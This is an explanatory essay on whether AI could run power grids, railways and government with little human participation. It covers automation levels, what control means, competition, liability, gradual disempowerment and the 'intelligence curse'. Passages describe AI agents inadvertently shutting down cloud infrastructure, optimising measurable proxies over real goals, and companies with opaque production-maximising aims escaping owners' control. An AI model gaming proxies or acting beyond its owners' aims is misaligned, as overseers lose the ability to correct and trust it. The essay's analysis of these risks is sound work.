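# Could AI run critical systems with little or no human participation, and what would be lost?

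## What it means to leave people out of a critical system

A critical system, such as a power grid, railway or benefits agency, is one whose failure quickly endangers many people or stops a society from working. Machines have long helped people run these systems, and artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of work that machines can take over. The worry is that very capable AI will end up in charge of transport, infrastructure and government, with people having no meaningful part in running them. In the usual account, this could happen without anyone planning it or any machine seizing control. The worry is hard to assess, partly because "leaving people out" can mean several different things.

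### The five parts people play

Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2002. Metro Service, which handles daily operations, reports 370,000 passengers and 30,000 departures a day. The trains are run by a type of automatic control system that predates today's AI. According to METRO Magazine, the metro said that relying on drivers would cost more and carry a higher risk of problems.

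People can play five roles in a critical system: operating it, supervising it, standing by as its backup, setting its goals, and contesting its decisions. In Copenhagen, people have largely stopped operating the trains, in the sense of driving them, but they still play the other four roles. Each of those could be removed without the others.

Controllers in a control room supervise the Copenhagen metro. Metro Service's job description, *Traffic Controller*, says that no human being drives the metro and that this puts great responsibility on the controller, who manages all the traffic after four to five months of training. An undated profile, Intelligent Transport's *Copenhagen Metro*, put the control-room staff at about 30, with at least five on duty at the morning and afternoon peaks. Supervision would disappear even with these posts still filled if software chose what appeared on the screens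 and the controllers lost the habit of checking the information behind them. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do.

The metro's stewards are supposed to take over when the automatic system fails. They spend their days helping passengers, but they can also drive a train by hand. Metro Service trains them in 10 to 12 weeks, on a course that covers customer service, ticketing and violence prevention as well as railway safety and driving. A steward who almost never drives may drive poorly when needed, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Without continued practice, even certified stewards are no longer a working backup.

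The metro's goals come from above the staff who run it. The Danish state and the municipalities of Copenhagen and Frederiksberg own the metro company, which has overall responsibility and hires a private operator by public tender, according to Copenhagen Metro's *The operation and maintenance of the Metro is handled by Metro Service*. People could stop setting the goals even while everyone further down stayed at work. For example, the owners might each year approve whatever timetable and budget a planning model recommends, because nobody involved could produce a better one. Even if the metro brought back its drivers, they would be following a plan that no person had really chosen.

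Passengers can also contest what the system does to them. Someone unhappy about a claim under the metro's travel guarantee can complain to customer service and then go to an appeal board for bus, train and metro, according to Life in Denmark's *Travel guarantee when using the metro*. This modest power would be useless if the board could no longer find out why the system had acted as it did, or could find out but not change anything.

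The word "driverless" describes only one of the five parts. Saying that AI "runs" a power grid or a welfare office is similarly vague unless we specify which parts people have given up.

### Ten levels and four functions

A common shorthand classifies systems by people's relation to the loop, the machine's cycle of action. People are *in the loop* when the machine needs their approval for each action. They are *on the loop* when they watch and can intervene, as Copenhagen's traffic controllers do. They are *out of the loop* when no one can intervene in time or with understanding, even if rules give them the right to step in.

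There is a finer scale, and it came from underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles, with their cameras and mechanical arms, at depths where divers cannot safely work. They laid out ten levels of automation in a table three pages long. Most later writers use a condensed version:

| Level | What the computer does |
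|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
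| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at levels 6 and 7. Staying on the loop becomes harder at levels 8 and 9, because it is hard to interrupt an action you haven't heard about. Level 10 leaves people out, and Sheridan and Verplank did not expect to see it soon. At the time, nobody had such machines or knew how to build them.

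A system's level on the scale can differ from its level in practice. Suppose a machine at level 6 gives its operator two seconds to veto a decision that takes ten minutes to understand. The operator can veto the decision but has no time to judge it, so in practice the machine decides alone.

A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In an imaginary benefits office, software collects the records, scores each claim for risk of fraud and stops the payments, while an official signs every decision. The official sees only the records that the software collected and a score that he or she cannot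 reconstruct, so the signature may add very little. In another office, which also has "a human in the process", an official might gather the facts by interview and then have to follow the computer's ruling. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the official who remains is doing a different job than before.

### What control consists of

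Levels and functions describe how labour is divided, but not what a person or a city needs in order to be in control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control to AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to "set and get goals", which means choosing goals that are plausibly within reach but not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieving them.

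On their account, control requires four things. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. Control also requires a working control loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again. It requires enough capacity to counteract disturbances from the surroundings, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the smaller parts must fit the larger goal and one another.

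Their example is an office that somebody wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C. This takes a thermostat that reads the temperature correctly and a heater strong enough for the weather. If the heater is too weak, the owner can still turn the dial, but the room stays cold. The same thing could happen in a control room. Five controllers may easily steer a metro around one stalled train but be unable to handle thirty small faults at once, a kind of failure that Chin and colleagues list under insufficient variety. The controllers would still have the authority to intervene, but there would be too few of them.

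On this account, control is relative to who has it and at what level. Copenhagen could remove the drivers from its metro and still control it, provided that the city sets the goals and gets the service. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts overwhelmed by fake AI-generated evidence, where judges lose control of the proceedings.

Chin and colleagues' definition is loose in places. It leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to those who set a goal, which makes it awkward to apply to a public that has slowly lowered its goals to whatever the system delivers. They do treat swapping productive goals for unproductive ones as a failure, but they offer no outside standard for telling which is which. The clause about foregone conclusions is meant to rule out cases like the sunrise, which people want and reliably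 get but do not control. By the same reasoning, the owners of a fully automatic railway would not control its trains if the trains would run well whatever the owners did or failed to do.

Chin and colleagues say that watching a system and shaping its conditions until it moves the right way is already a good part of what they mean by control. They are replying to two arguments they report against talking about a loss of control. One is that people never had control and so cannot lose it. The other is that outsiders can only nudge a political system, not command it. Their reply seems right. A transport ministry that can order more night trains and then see them run is in a different position from one that cannot, even if neither strictly commands its railway.

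### The worry since 1909

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds them, houses them and carries their conversations. The Machine is still their tool in theory, but the people who understood all of it have died. Although they left full directions, each successor has mastered only a portion, so every year the attendants serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The story is best at showing how hard it is to contest decisions. When the music develops a fault, the heroine complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that she can complain to it only through the committee she is already talking to. Eventually that committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. As the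 breakdown spreads, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

Fiction can show what a situation would look like, but it isn't evidence that the situation is coming. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer to explaining how it could happen. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine must stay subject to its makers because they made it. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, draughts programs of the day could already beat the people who wrote them. Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand anything such a machine did, but argued that they might understand it too late, because the machine works faster than they do.

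Wiener also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the knowledge of when to stop it. He compared people who have only the power to patients with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves can be sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Even with a working off switch, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The problem can also arise when events move slowly. In Wiener's other example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output. Its owner could halt the line on any day, but goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

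The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, moved the question from machines to institutions by asking "What governs?" instead of the usual "Who governs?". In a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he wondered whether an advanced technological society has requirements that effectively rule it, whoever ostensibly holds power. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, highlights his term "reverse adaptation", which describes people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. People would then stop setting the goals, even if every official stayed in post.

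The bluntest version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a long passage by him that Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still thought the reasoning in this passage deserved an answer.

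Kaczynski's argument begins by supposing that machines can do everything better than people can. He predicted that people would then drift into dependence on machines, rather than deliberately hand over power or have machines seize it. People would let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turned out better. Society would grow more complicated, until no one could intelligently make the decisions needed to keep it going. By then people would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". He also described a second possibility, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. The recent hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, partly overlaps with his argument.

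When Joy put his worries about such futures to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is odd reassurance, since Kaczynski was describing that same gradual process. A better reply is that dependence alone proves little about who is in control. Switching off the electricity supply for good would already be a catastrophe, but engineers still control the grid because they can repair it, redesign it and run it differently. Kaczynski's argument requires that people lose those abilities, which he asserted but did not show.

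### Four questions for the evidence

Kaczynski simply assumed that AI could run critical systems. That work includes handling rare emergencies, and success on ordinary days doesn't show that AI can handle them. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, certainly have access to some critical systems already. By July 2026, Chin and colleagues could cite agents that were working on the code of Amazon Web Services, the cloud platform, and inadvertently shut it down, disrupting communications around the world. An agent can have the access and skill to change such a system without being able to keep it running.

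Incentives can push people out of critical systems. Copenhagen left drivers out of its metro for cost and reliability, and other owners can make the same calculation. But saving money on drivers doesn't automatically justify cutting controllers or appeal boards, and law, liability or public distrust may keep people in place even where removing them would save money.

People who have been left out of a system may have the formal right to take back control without being able to. To do so, they must have enough time, be able to see what is happening, and still have the skill, and there must be enough of them. Researchers can test all of these conditions with experiments and accident reports.

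Whether the loss matters when machines perform well depends on why one values human participation. Someone who values it only as a safeguard against failure should care less about it as failures become rarer. But a good safety record will not satisfy someone who thinks that people ought to have a hand in governing the systems they live under. Measurements of performance will not settle this disagreement, because it is philosophical.

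## Why competition might push people out, and what slows it

Copenhagen hires its metro operator by public tender. Two companies could bid for the next contract with nearly identical plans, except that one would keep five controllers on duty at the busiest hours and the other would keep two, because its software handles most faults without help. The second bid would be cheaper, and on almost every day of the year passengers would not notice the difference.

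The argument that competition will push people out of critical systems generalises from cases like this one. A human check takes time and money. A company that drops the check can charge less or act faster, so its rivals must drop theirs too or lose business. Each removal looks reasonable to a manager weighing a few salaries against a small risk. But the removals add up until nobody has the time and knowledge to step in, and this can happen without anyone wanting or foreseeing it.

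The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explained why people might not see it coming. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that someone can measure quickly. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and reports may fall even if crime doesn't. Something similar could happen on a power grid. It is easy to count the minutes customers spend without electricity, but hard to tell whether the staff could still restart the network by hand. A manager whose bonus depends on the minutes has good reason to cancel the restart drills. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a while.

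In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagined a "production web" that forms as companies adopt software to manage their staff and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, start trading mainly with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow. Eventually even their own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and the outcome was the same. He compared such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person comes back.

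On Critch's account, persuading one company to keep its staff would change little. Competition explains why a company would run without people, but not why it would stop serving its owners, since a fully automated company could still do what they want. To explain that, Critch supposes that the companies' real objectives are opaque and roughly amount to maximising production. Without that supposition, a lot depends on implicit alignment, meaning how far institutions serve people only because they need them.

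In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) were more concerned with the effect on people, which they called enfeeblement. As AI takes over intellectual work, people have fewer reasons to learn how things work. Once they have lost that knowledge, their only practical response to a new problem may be to rely on AI even more. People may also be unwilling to pay for an easy way to switch off the AI in a power grid, since it would make the supply less reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes enfeeblement as a systemic risk, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

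The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are about safety, not human participation. Under pressure from foreign rivals, Ford set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Before the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, Union Carbide had cut maintenance and staff training as profits fell. These cases show that competition can weaken safety protections, but people remained in charge of both companies, and a jury eventually held Ford liable.

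### Who pays for the mistakes

Liability can reverse the result of the competition. Suppose two companies switch power lines on and off for grid owners, each making a million decisions a year. The software costs €1 per decision. One company also has an operator approve each decision, which takes about three minutes and costs another €2. The software makes ten serious mistakes a year at each company, and the operators catch eight of the ten at theirs. Each mistake that gets through blacks out a town and does €500,000 of damage. At first, the companies pay only a tenth of this, and households and businesses bear the rest.

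| Per year | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | €3.0 million | €1.0 million |
| Mistakes that get through | 2 | 10 |
| Total damage | €1.0 million | €5.0 million |
| Company's costs if it pays a tenth of the damage | €3.1 million | €1.5 million |
| Company's costs if it pays all the damage | €4.0 million | €6.0 million |

When the companies pay for a tenth of the damage, the one without operators can charge about half as much, and its rival must copy it or close. When they pay for all of it, the company with operators has costs €2 million lower, so competition favours keeping them. The operators cost €2 million and prevent €4 million of damage, so employing them saves the company money once it has to pay for more than half the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless. They argue that this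 would push companies to reduce risks and buy insurance, and would bring their prices closer to the full cost of what they do.

But liability protects the operators' jobs only while they catch enough mistakes. If better software made four serious mistakes a year and the operators still caught 80% of them, they would prevent €1.6 million of damage at a cost of €2 million. Even a company that had to pay for all the damage would let them go. A court also cannot make a company pay more than it has, so a blackout that costs billions would cost a small company much less than it costs the public. And it is hard to see whom anyone could sue over the gradual loss of people who know how to run a grid.

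People may also gamble when the risk is their own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but each Unsafe choice a player made raised their chance of losing everything if they won. For someone who always played Unsafe, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe.

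The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In a level race, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. These findings are exploratory, and neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses was supported. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that liability alone would be enough, because a company falling behind may gamble even with its own money.

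### Losing the staff before the machine is ready

Competition could leave a control room without operators before software can run it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. When people expect AI to take over a job, firms have less reason to train anyone for it, and individuals have less reason to learn it.

Suppose a job takes three years to learn and most people expect it to disappear in five. A trainee could count on only two years of full pay, so many would sensibly choose something else. When the experienced staff retire, the company finds nobody to hire and installs AI software whether or not it is ready. The expectation that the job would disappear has then helped cause its disappearance.

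Kulveit and colleagues offer this as reasoning and do not measure training. A shortage of operators should counter the effect somewhat by raising their pay and attracting trainees, but higher pay would also make the software look like an even better bargain. The problem is probably worst for work that takes a long time to learn. Copenhagen trains a traffic controller in four to five months, so it could recover from a bad forecast fairly quickly, while a country that had stopped training nuclear engineers would need longer.

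Government departments have no competitors, but their officials may still come to see their own deliberation as a source of delay. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen once AI can do most intellectual work. In this scenario, systems that compete for attention push visible crises to the top of the agenda. Officials then need to be seen to act quickly, and a committee that takes weeks looks too slow when an AI can answer at once. Each time officials bypass the committee, its members lose practice and standing, which makes it easier to bypass again. Elections and budget votes continue, but representatives mostly approve what the AI recommends.

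Sahoo also built a simulation. In its main equation, people's capacity to contest the machine's decisions shrinks each year by 8% times the share of decisions they delegate, plus another 9% if they don't use that capacity. If people delegated everything and never practiced, they would lose 17% a year and half their capacity in under four years. The simulation reaches a point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with ordinary safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions.

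These numbers are not persuasive. Nothing in the equation can raise capacity, and it leaves out the possibility that officials retrain, hire or rebel, so decline follows from the assumptions. Sahoo's check against US budgets is also unconvincing. It puts federal spending on prevention before the 2008 crisis at $150 billion and also at about 86% of all federal spending. Those figures conflict, because the government was spending well over $2 trillion a year. The paper states a worry clearly but provides little evidence for it. Its remedy deserves more attention. Sahoo proposes reserving some high-impact decisions for people and accepting the delay so that they keep the ability to decide.

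### Adoption is slower than invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them each happen at their own pace. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI.

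Slides by Narayanan list what slows each stage. A capable system may still be unreliable, and making it safe takes time. Organisations have to change how they work, and sometimes laws and norms have to change too. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades. The slides compare AI to the electrification of factories, where owners had to reorganise production as well as buy motors.

Impressive new models do not refute this view, because it is about adoption rather than ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly wrote that readers who had warmed to the thesis after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 had possibly misunderstood it.

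Critical systems face some obstacles to automation that other businesses don't. Many are local monopolies, so no rival can undercut them directly. Regulators often have to approve changes. A visible accident can also set a technology back for years, as accidents did to nuclear power in several countries.

But slow adoption doesn't refute the competition argument, which doesn't depend on when people are removed. Most of these obstacles would delay their removal without preventing it, and some should weaken as software becomes more reliable and organisations adapt. Law is a more lasting obstacle. A rule that every grid must have a licensed operator on duty applies to every company in the market, so none can gain an advantage by dismissing its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that more people will work at controlling AI probably depends on rules like this, because competing companies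 would otherwise have reason to cut those jobs to save money.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) repeat that product development, workflows and regulation slow AI's effect on jobs. They concede that attackers face no such delay, since a hacker doesn't have to reorganise a company. They would invest in resilience, meaning the ability of places such as hospitals and power grids to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than restrict what AI companies may release. Keeping staff who can run a grid by hand would fit that policy well. But resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of these. Fast attacks could also give a grid owner a reason to hand the grid's defence to AI in a hurry, and years of cautious adoption would then make little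 difference.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He examines two of them closely, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that their feedback loops only make matters worse while people look on. Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters fought for limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, because their institutions differ.

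He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of very powerful AI disrupt society enough to redirect AI itself. This could happen before such AI exists.

The objection applies fully to Sahoo's equation, which Jedlička does not discuss, but less well to Christiano and Critch, who both include resistance in their stories and assume that it fails. Christiano describes popular pushes for reform and states that slow down. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut the production web down, and the governments find that they could do so only through civil war. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work, and Jedlička's examples don't settle it. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could gradually lose influence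 for a long time before any unrest broke out. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it.

Resistance is likely to work best early, while people still have labour to withhold. A strike by grid controllers is a serious threat today, but it would not be if the grid ran without them. Christiano also warned that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, the public may never see the medium-sized failure that would move it to act.

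### The calls to slow down in 2026

Some of the resistance has come from inside the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

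Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These calls suggest that competitors see the trap they are in and want a rule that binds their rivals as well. In the switching example, a company that wanted to keep its operators would ask for the same thing. A less flattering explanation is that large companies like rules that suit them. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

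The letter and the essay are only proposals, and they are about building stronger AI, whereas a grid company could dismiss its operators and use models already on sale. California decided in November to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported that month. This was a much smaller step than either proposal, but it restricted machines already in use.

Restraint by only one country or company may not last. In Christiano's story, the states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or lose significance. Politicians already reason this way. According to Reuters, Trump said in November 2026 that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes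 the use of arms-race talk about China to justify abandoning long-established methods of setting acceptable risk.

The reply is strongest for armies and AI companies, which can lose by being slower. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10% chance of human extinction because they think the alternative is a 99% chance of losing a war. Restraint may spread too, since players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to switch to the safe option after a rival had chosen it. But a government afraid of losing a war may not wait to find out whether its rival will show restraint.

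For a power grid or a benefits office, the reply is much weaker. The operators in the switching example cost €2 million a year. If their grid served a million households, keeping them would cost each household €2 a year, and no foreign competitor could take the grid's customers away. A country could afford many such checks on its own. The cost would be harder to afford if the country kept people in every part of its economy while its rivals did not.

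## Whether institutions would still serve people they no longer need

Even a country that could afford to keep people in its critical systems would need a reason to do it. Governments and companies now have a strong one, because they cannot manage without people. A state that lives on income tax loses money when its workers are too ill or too badly educated to earn much, so spending on hospitals and schools partly pays for itself. An army needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. In Petrograd in 1917, many soldiers joined the crowds they had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days.

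Institutions depend on people to work and fight, which gives them a reason to serve people's interests apart from votes or rules. Kulveit and colleagues call this effect implicit alignment. If AI could do the work and fight the wars, people would have to rely on votes, rules and goodwill.

### The six claims

The argument for gradual disempowerment runs as follows:

1. Institutions such as governments and markets now give people what they want fairly well, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
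2. People keep institutions that way explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
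5. Institutions affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the first claim. It objects that the rest of the argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, and that a public already bad at spotting failures may be unable to correct new ones. If so, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but are also less able to stop institutions from serving them worse.

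The second claim is the hardest to test, because no state has ever run without human labour. Retired people are some evidence against it, since many democracies spend heavily on them even though they no longer work. Votes and savings seem to protect them well. But workers also have reasons to support this spending, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The treatment of retired people is therefore little evidence of how a state would treat a whole population it didn't need.

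The fifth claim is that changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Suppose most income goes to companies that run on AI. They spend some of it on lobbying and win laws that make workers cheaper to replace. AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, and people who spend their days with AI come to see human officials as slow and unreliable. Workers then have less money and less public sympathy to help them oppose the next law. *Memetic Capture (2026)* puts culture at the start of this spiral, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms on social media have radicalised politics and eroded trust. Even if they have, they did so without replacing the people who work, vote and legislate, so the algorithms are a weak precedent for a spiral that depends on replacing those people.

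### A smaller share of a larger economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In the absolute kind, they can no longer get what they need, for instance because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers the clearest economic case for the relative kind. It models a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the know-how to do all economically useful work with computers. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth would stall if it didn't expand. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, policing and decision-making, which cover most of the work of running critical systems. Other work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps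 judging court cases, is supplementary, meaning that the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it.

In the model, computing power grows without limit while the supply of human skill stays fixed. Any bottleneck left entirely to people would eventually limit growth, so the economy automates every bottleneck. People may still do some of this work alongside machines, but growth no longer depends on their labor.

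Today labour and machines roughly multiply each other's output, so a port with cranes but no operators unloads nothing. In the AGI economy their contributions add up instead. Let Q be the economy's computing power, and H the computing power needed to replace every worker. Workers' share of income is at most H / (Q + H), because nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the job. As Q grows, that share falls towards zero.

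In a hypothetical country with 10 million workers, each earns €60,000 a year because the computing power to replace one worker would cost that much.

| Total wages | Income from computing power | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| €0.6 trillion | €0.6 trillion | 50% |
| €0.6 trillion | €5.4 trillion | 10% |
| €0.6 trillion | €59.4 trillion | 1% |

By the last row, nobody's pay has fallen, but a general strike would cost the country 1% of its income instead of half. A government that taxed all income at the same rate would get 99% of its revenue from computing power. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

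The model gives less support to absolute disempowerment. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A small group of workers could always leave, set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much by staying. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers also need farmland, they have to bid against data centres for it. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, but tenants, who pay rent rather than receive it, could still be worse off. The proof also assumes competitive markets in which people keep what they own, and whether a state would go on protecting them is the point in dispute.

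Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the model's rigour and describe its result as a possible and radical future. The result concerns the long run, with no estimate of when that would arrive. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns, though this would need a state willing to do it.

### States that live on oil

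Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to one such source, oil. Economists speak of a "resource curse" because many countries rich in oil or minerals serve their citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do. One explanation is that better schools don't bring in more oil money, so rulers don't build them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it wouldn't run out and, unlike oil, could also replace soldiers and officials.

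They suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold would be rich countries' government revenue starting to look like that of countries that get much of theirs from oil or mining. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average country's government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's.

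But dependence on resources is a poor warning sign. Norway and Congo depend on resources about equally, yet Norway is among the best places to live, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. A commenter on the essays objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, because Congo has been through long wars and much of its mineral wealth is still in the ground, bringing in no money.

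Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who point out that both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, were each ruled by a single autocrat for decades afterwards and earned similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt.

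So an autocrat who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them. This contradicts *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks (2026)*, which wrongly includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. But Eibl and Hertog's explanation is not very reassuring, because the autocrat still depends on the people, through fear of revolt instead of need for taxes. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear as well.

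Democracy seems to offer better protection. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Today's democracies would likewise have elections and courts in place before AI revenue arrived. However, Norwegians still staff the ministries, the army and the oil platforms, and most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norwegian voters have kept control of wealth they didn't produce, but we can't infer from their example whether voters could do so if the state didn't need them for anything.

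The token-tax paper proposes that governments tax the use of AI early, while they still have a reason to share the proceeds. The timing makes sense, but such a tax would also make the state less dependent on its workers. It would protect people better if the money became theirs. Tom Davidson, a critic of the gradual disempowerment argument, has sketched a scheme in which the state would give everyone a sum from AI taxes that they would be legally required to invest, spending only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget.

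### Owners and figureheads

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone could. Humans would stop earning wages but would still own the companies and data centres. An owner could tell an AI to make as much money as possible for them without losing ground to competitors. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap new copies would push their pay down towards their running costs, leaving them little to save. People with money would also still choose which films and news to pay for.

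As for the state, Davidson asks how presidents and heads of AI companies would end up powerless, since they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and are few enough to strike a deal. Davidson concludes that the story is convincing only if it includes either misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its owners don't share, or power concentrated in a small group of people. Scenarios in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI seem to Davidson about ten times less likely. And if AI were aligned and more competent than people, handing decisions to it could be good.

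Kulveit replied under the post that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. But one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that wages make a difference, because a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner left without a pension may starve.

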